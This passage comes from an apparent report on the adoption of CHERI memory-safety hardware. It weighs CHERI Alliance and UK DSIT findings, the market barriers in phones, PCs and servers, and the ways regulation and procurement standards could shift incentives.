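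The government also paid the Alliance to study how far adoption had progressed. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026) gives the aim as a "clear, credible, and independent view", which is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's role as a promoter. The evidence came from public sources, technical developments and contact with organisations in the field (Finney, *Introducing the CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026*).

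The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* found that adoption was growing but consisted mostly of evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. Software was developing quickly, but most organisations still relied on FPGAs, prototype chips or early microcontrollers. The UK was the most active country. The Alliance promotes CHERI and has little reason to understate its use, so the finding that adoption was still limited is probably reliable.

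The Alliance names six main obstacles:

- too few production chips
- separate and incompatible sets of development tools
- a shortage of skilled engineers
- gaps in safety and security certification
- an unfinished standard
- limited commercial demand

It also lists Microsoft, Google, Apple and Ericsson among the important contributors. Contributing does not commit them to selling a CHERI product, since large companies often join research on technologies they may never use.

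### The government's earlier research

*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), examined the market using company databases, published work, interviews and surveys. It identified 394 companies in the potential UK market, and a core group of 136 companies with an estimated 875 people who had experience of CHERI. The estimate of 875 is rough because it assumes about seven people per company, based on a 2022 survey.

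The researchers thought makers of embedded devices would adopt CHERI first. Embedded processors are simpler and cheaper to design, and a new product may have little old software to convert. Industrial equipment looked especially suitable because it stays in use for a long time and is expensive to patch.

Other sectors had stronger reasons for delay. Telecoms companies own a lot of expensive equipment and replace it slowly. Carmakers depend on long supply chains and must meet different rules in different countries. Defence buyers were interested, and the government could influence them directly through its purchasing, but secrecy might keep them from sharing what they learned. Black also expects defence to be the first commercial market.

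The researchers found that awareness was mostly limited to technical staff. They advised the government to approach senior managers and present CHERI as an investment that could reduce maintenance costs. That argument still needs evidence. At a CHERI conference, Finn (2026, *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*) asked the community for "clear evidence-based adoption stories", which suggests that the government did not yet have enough.

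### Why phones, PCs and servers have not adopted it

The DSIT researchers describe a deadlock. Hardware companies will not make a chip that has no software, and software companies will not adapt their programs before the chip exists. Most customers don't know about the risk, so they don't break the deadlock by demanding safer processors.

CHERI is particularly hard to introduce in phones, where it would have to compete for chip space with features that customers notice, such as better cameras or longer battery life. Each new design is slow and expensive to develop. A few companies control the main operating systems, and Arm's architecture dominates the processors, so CHERI cannot start in a small part of the market and spread. One of these companies would have to decide to convert almost everything.

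Assessments of how much work the software would take differ. The Digital Security by Design evaluators called the work of updating mobile systems "prohibitive" without demand from a major supplier. Davis reports that it took about 18 person-months to get the Chromium browser, which has over 40 million lines of code, to basic functionality on CHERI. He says Chromium's security team of roughly 100 people puts in that much work in less than a week.

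Davis's comparison understates the work involved. The developers were experts, and they got only basic functionality running, which is far from a finished browser. A phone company would also have to persuade the makers of many apps to recompile them, or run the old versions without full protection. Programs that use many pointers might also run more slowly, as the JavaScript interpreter did on Morello. Adapting any one program is therefore probably less of an obstacle than getting so many companies to do it at once.

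Most PCs and servers use x86 processors from Intel and AMD, but Davis lists only RISC-V and Arm as the instruction sets that CHERI extends today. He expects several companies to send 64-bit RISC-V designs for manufacture soon, but thinks the first may be too slow to run large programs such as Chromium comfortably.

Memory tagging probably further weakens the incentive to adopt CHERI, because companies can adopt tagging with far fewer changes to their software. A company that has just paid for tagging may decide the extra protection from CHERI is not worth another change. But successful attacks on tagged systems, such as Calif's macOS exploit, could persuade some companies that they need both.

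### Regulation and memory-safety standards

Governments could change these incentives by making manufacturers responsible for insecure products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this for products with digital components sold in the EU. SCI Semiconductor's *ICENI* (2025) summarises the Act as requiring manufacturers to assess the risks, design the product to deal with them, and deliver it with secure default settings. Manufacturers had to start reporting vulnerabilities in September 2026, and the main design requirements take effect later.

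Black argues that the law will affect chip suppliers too, because the company that sells the finished product is liable but depends on the parts it buys. This is plausible, since a manufacturer that has to provide security updates for years could save money if fewer memory errors were exploitable.

The law does not require CHERI, and a manufacturer could also meet its obligations with Rust, memory tagging, careful testing and prompt updates. SCI's investors say that its chip will help customers meet many of the law's reporting requirements, but the chip could at most reduce the number of exploited bugs that customers have to report.

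Supporters also cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to a security product crashed millions of Windows computers. The Digital Security by Design evaluators put the reported losses at $5.4 billion and blame memory-unsafe programming. The fault was an out-of-bounds read inside the Windows kernel. CHERI would have blocked that read, but the computers would still have crashed. Running the faulty component in a compartment might have kept them working, but that would have required a major redesign.

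A more direct proposal is to define memory safety in a standard and make it a condition of public contracts. The DSIT researchers recommended that government buyers ask for memory safety and publish guidance on which methods qualify. The evaluators made a similar recommendation, particularly for defence and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would give chipmakers a reason to invest before ordinary customers ask for safer processors.

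The effect on CHERI would depend on how the standard defines memory safety. If it accepted any measure that makes attacks harder, most companies would probably choose memory tagging because it disrupts their software least. If it required protection that does not depend on chance or secrets, new products could use Rust, and CHERI would be most attractive to companies with large amounts of old C and C++ code. A strict rule introduced before enough chips were available could leave buyers with one or two small suppliers.
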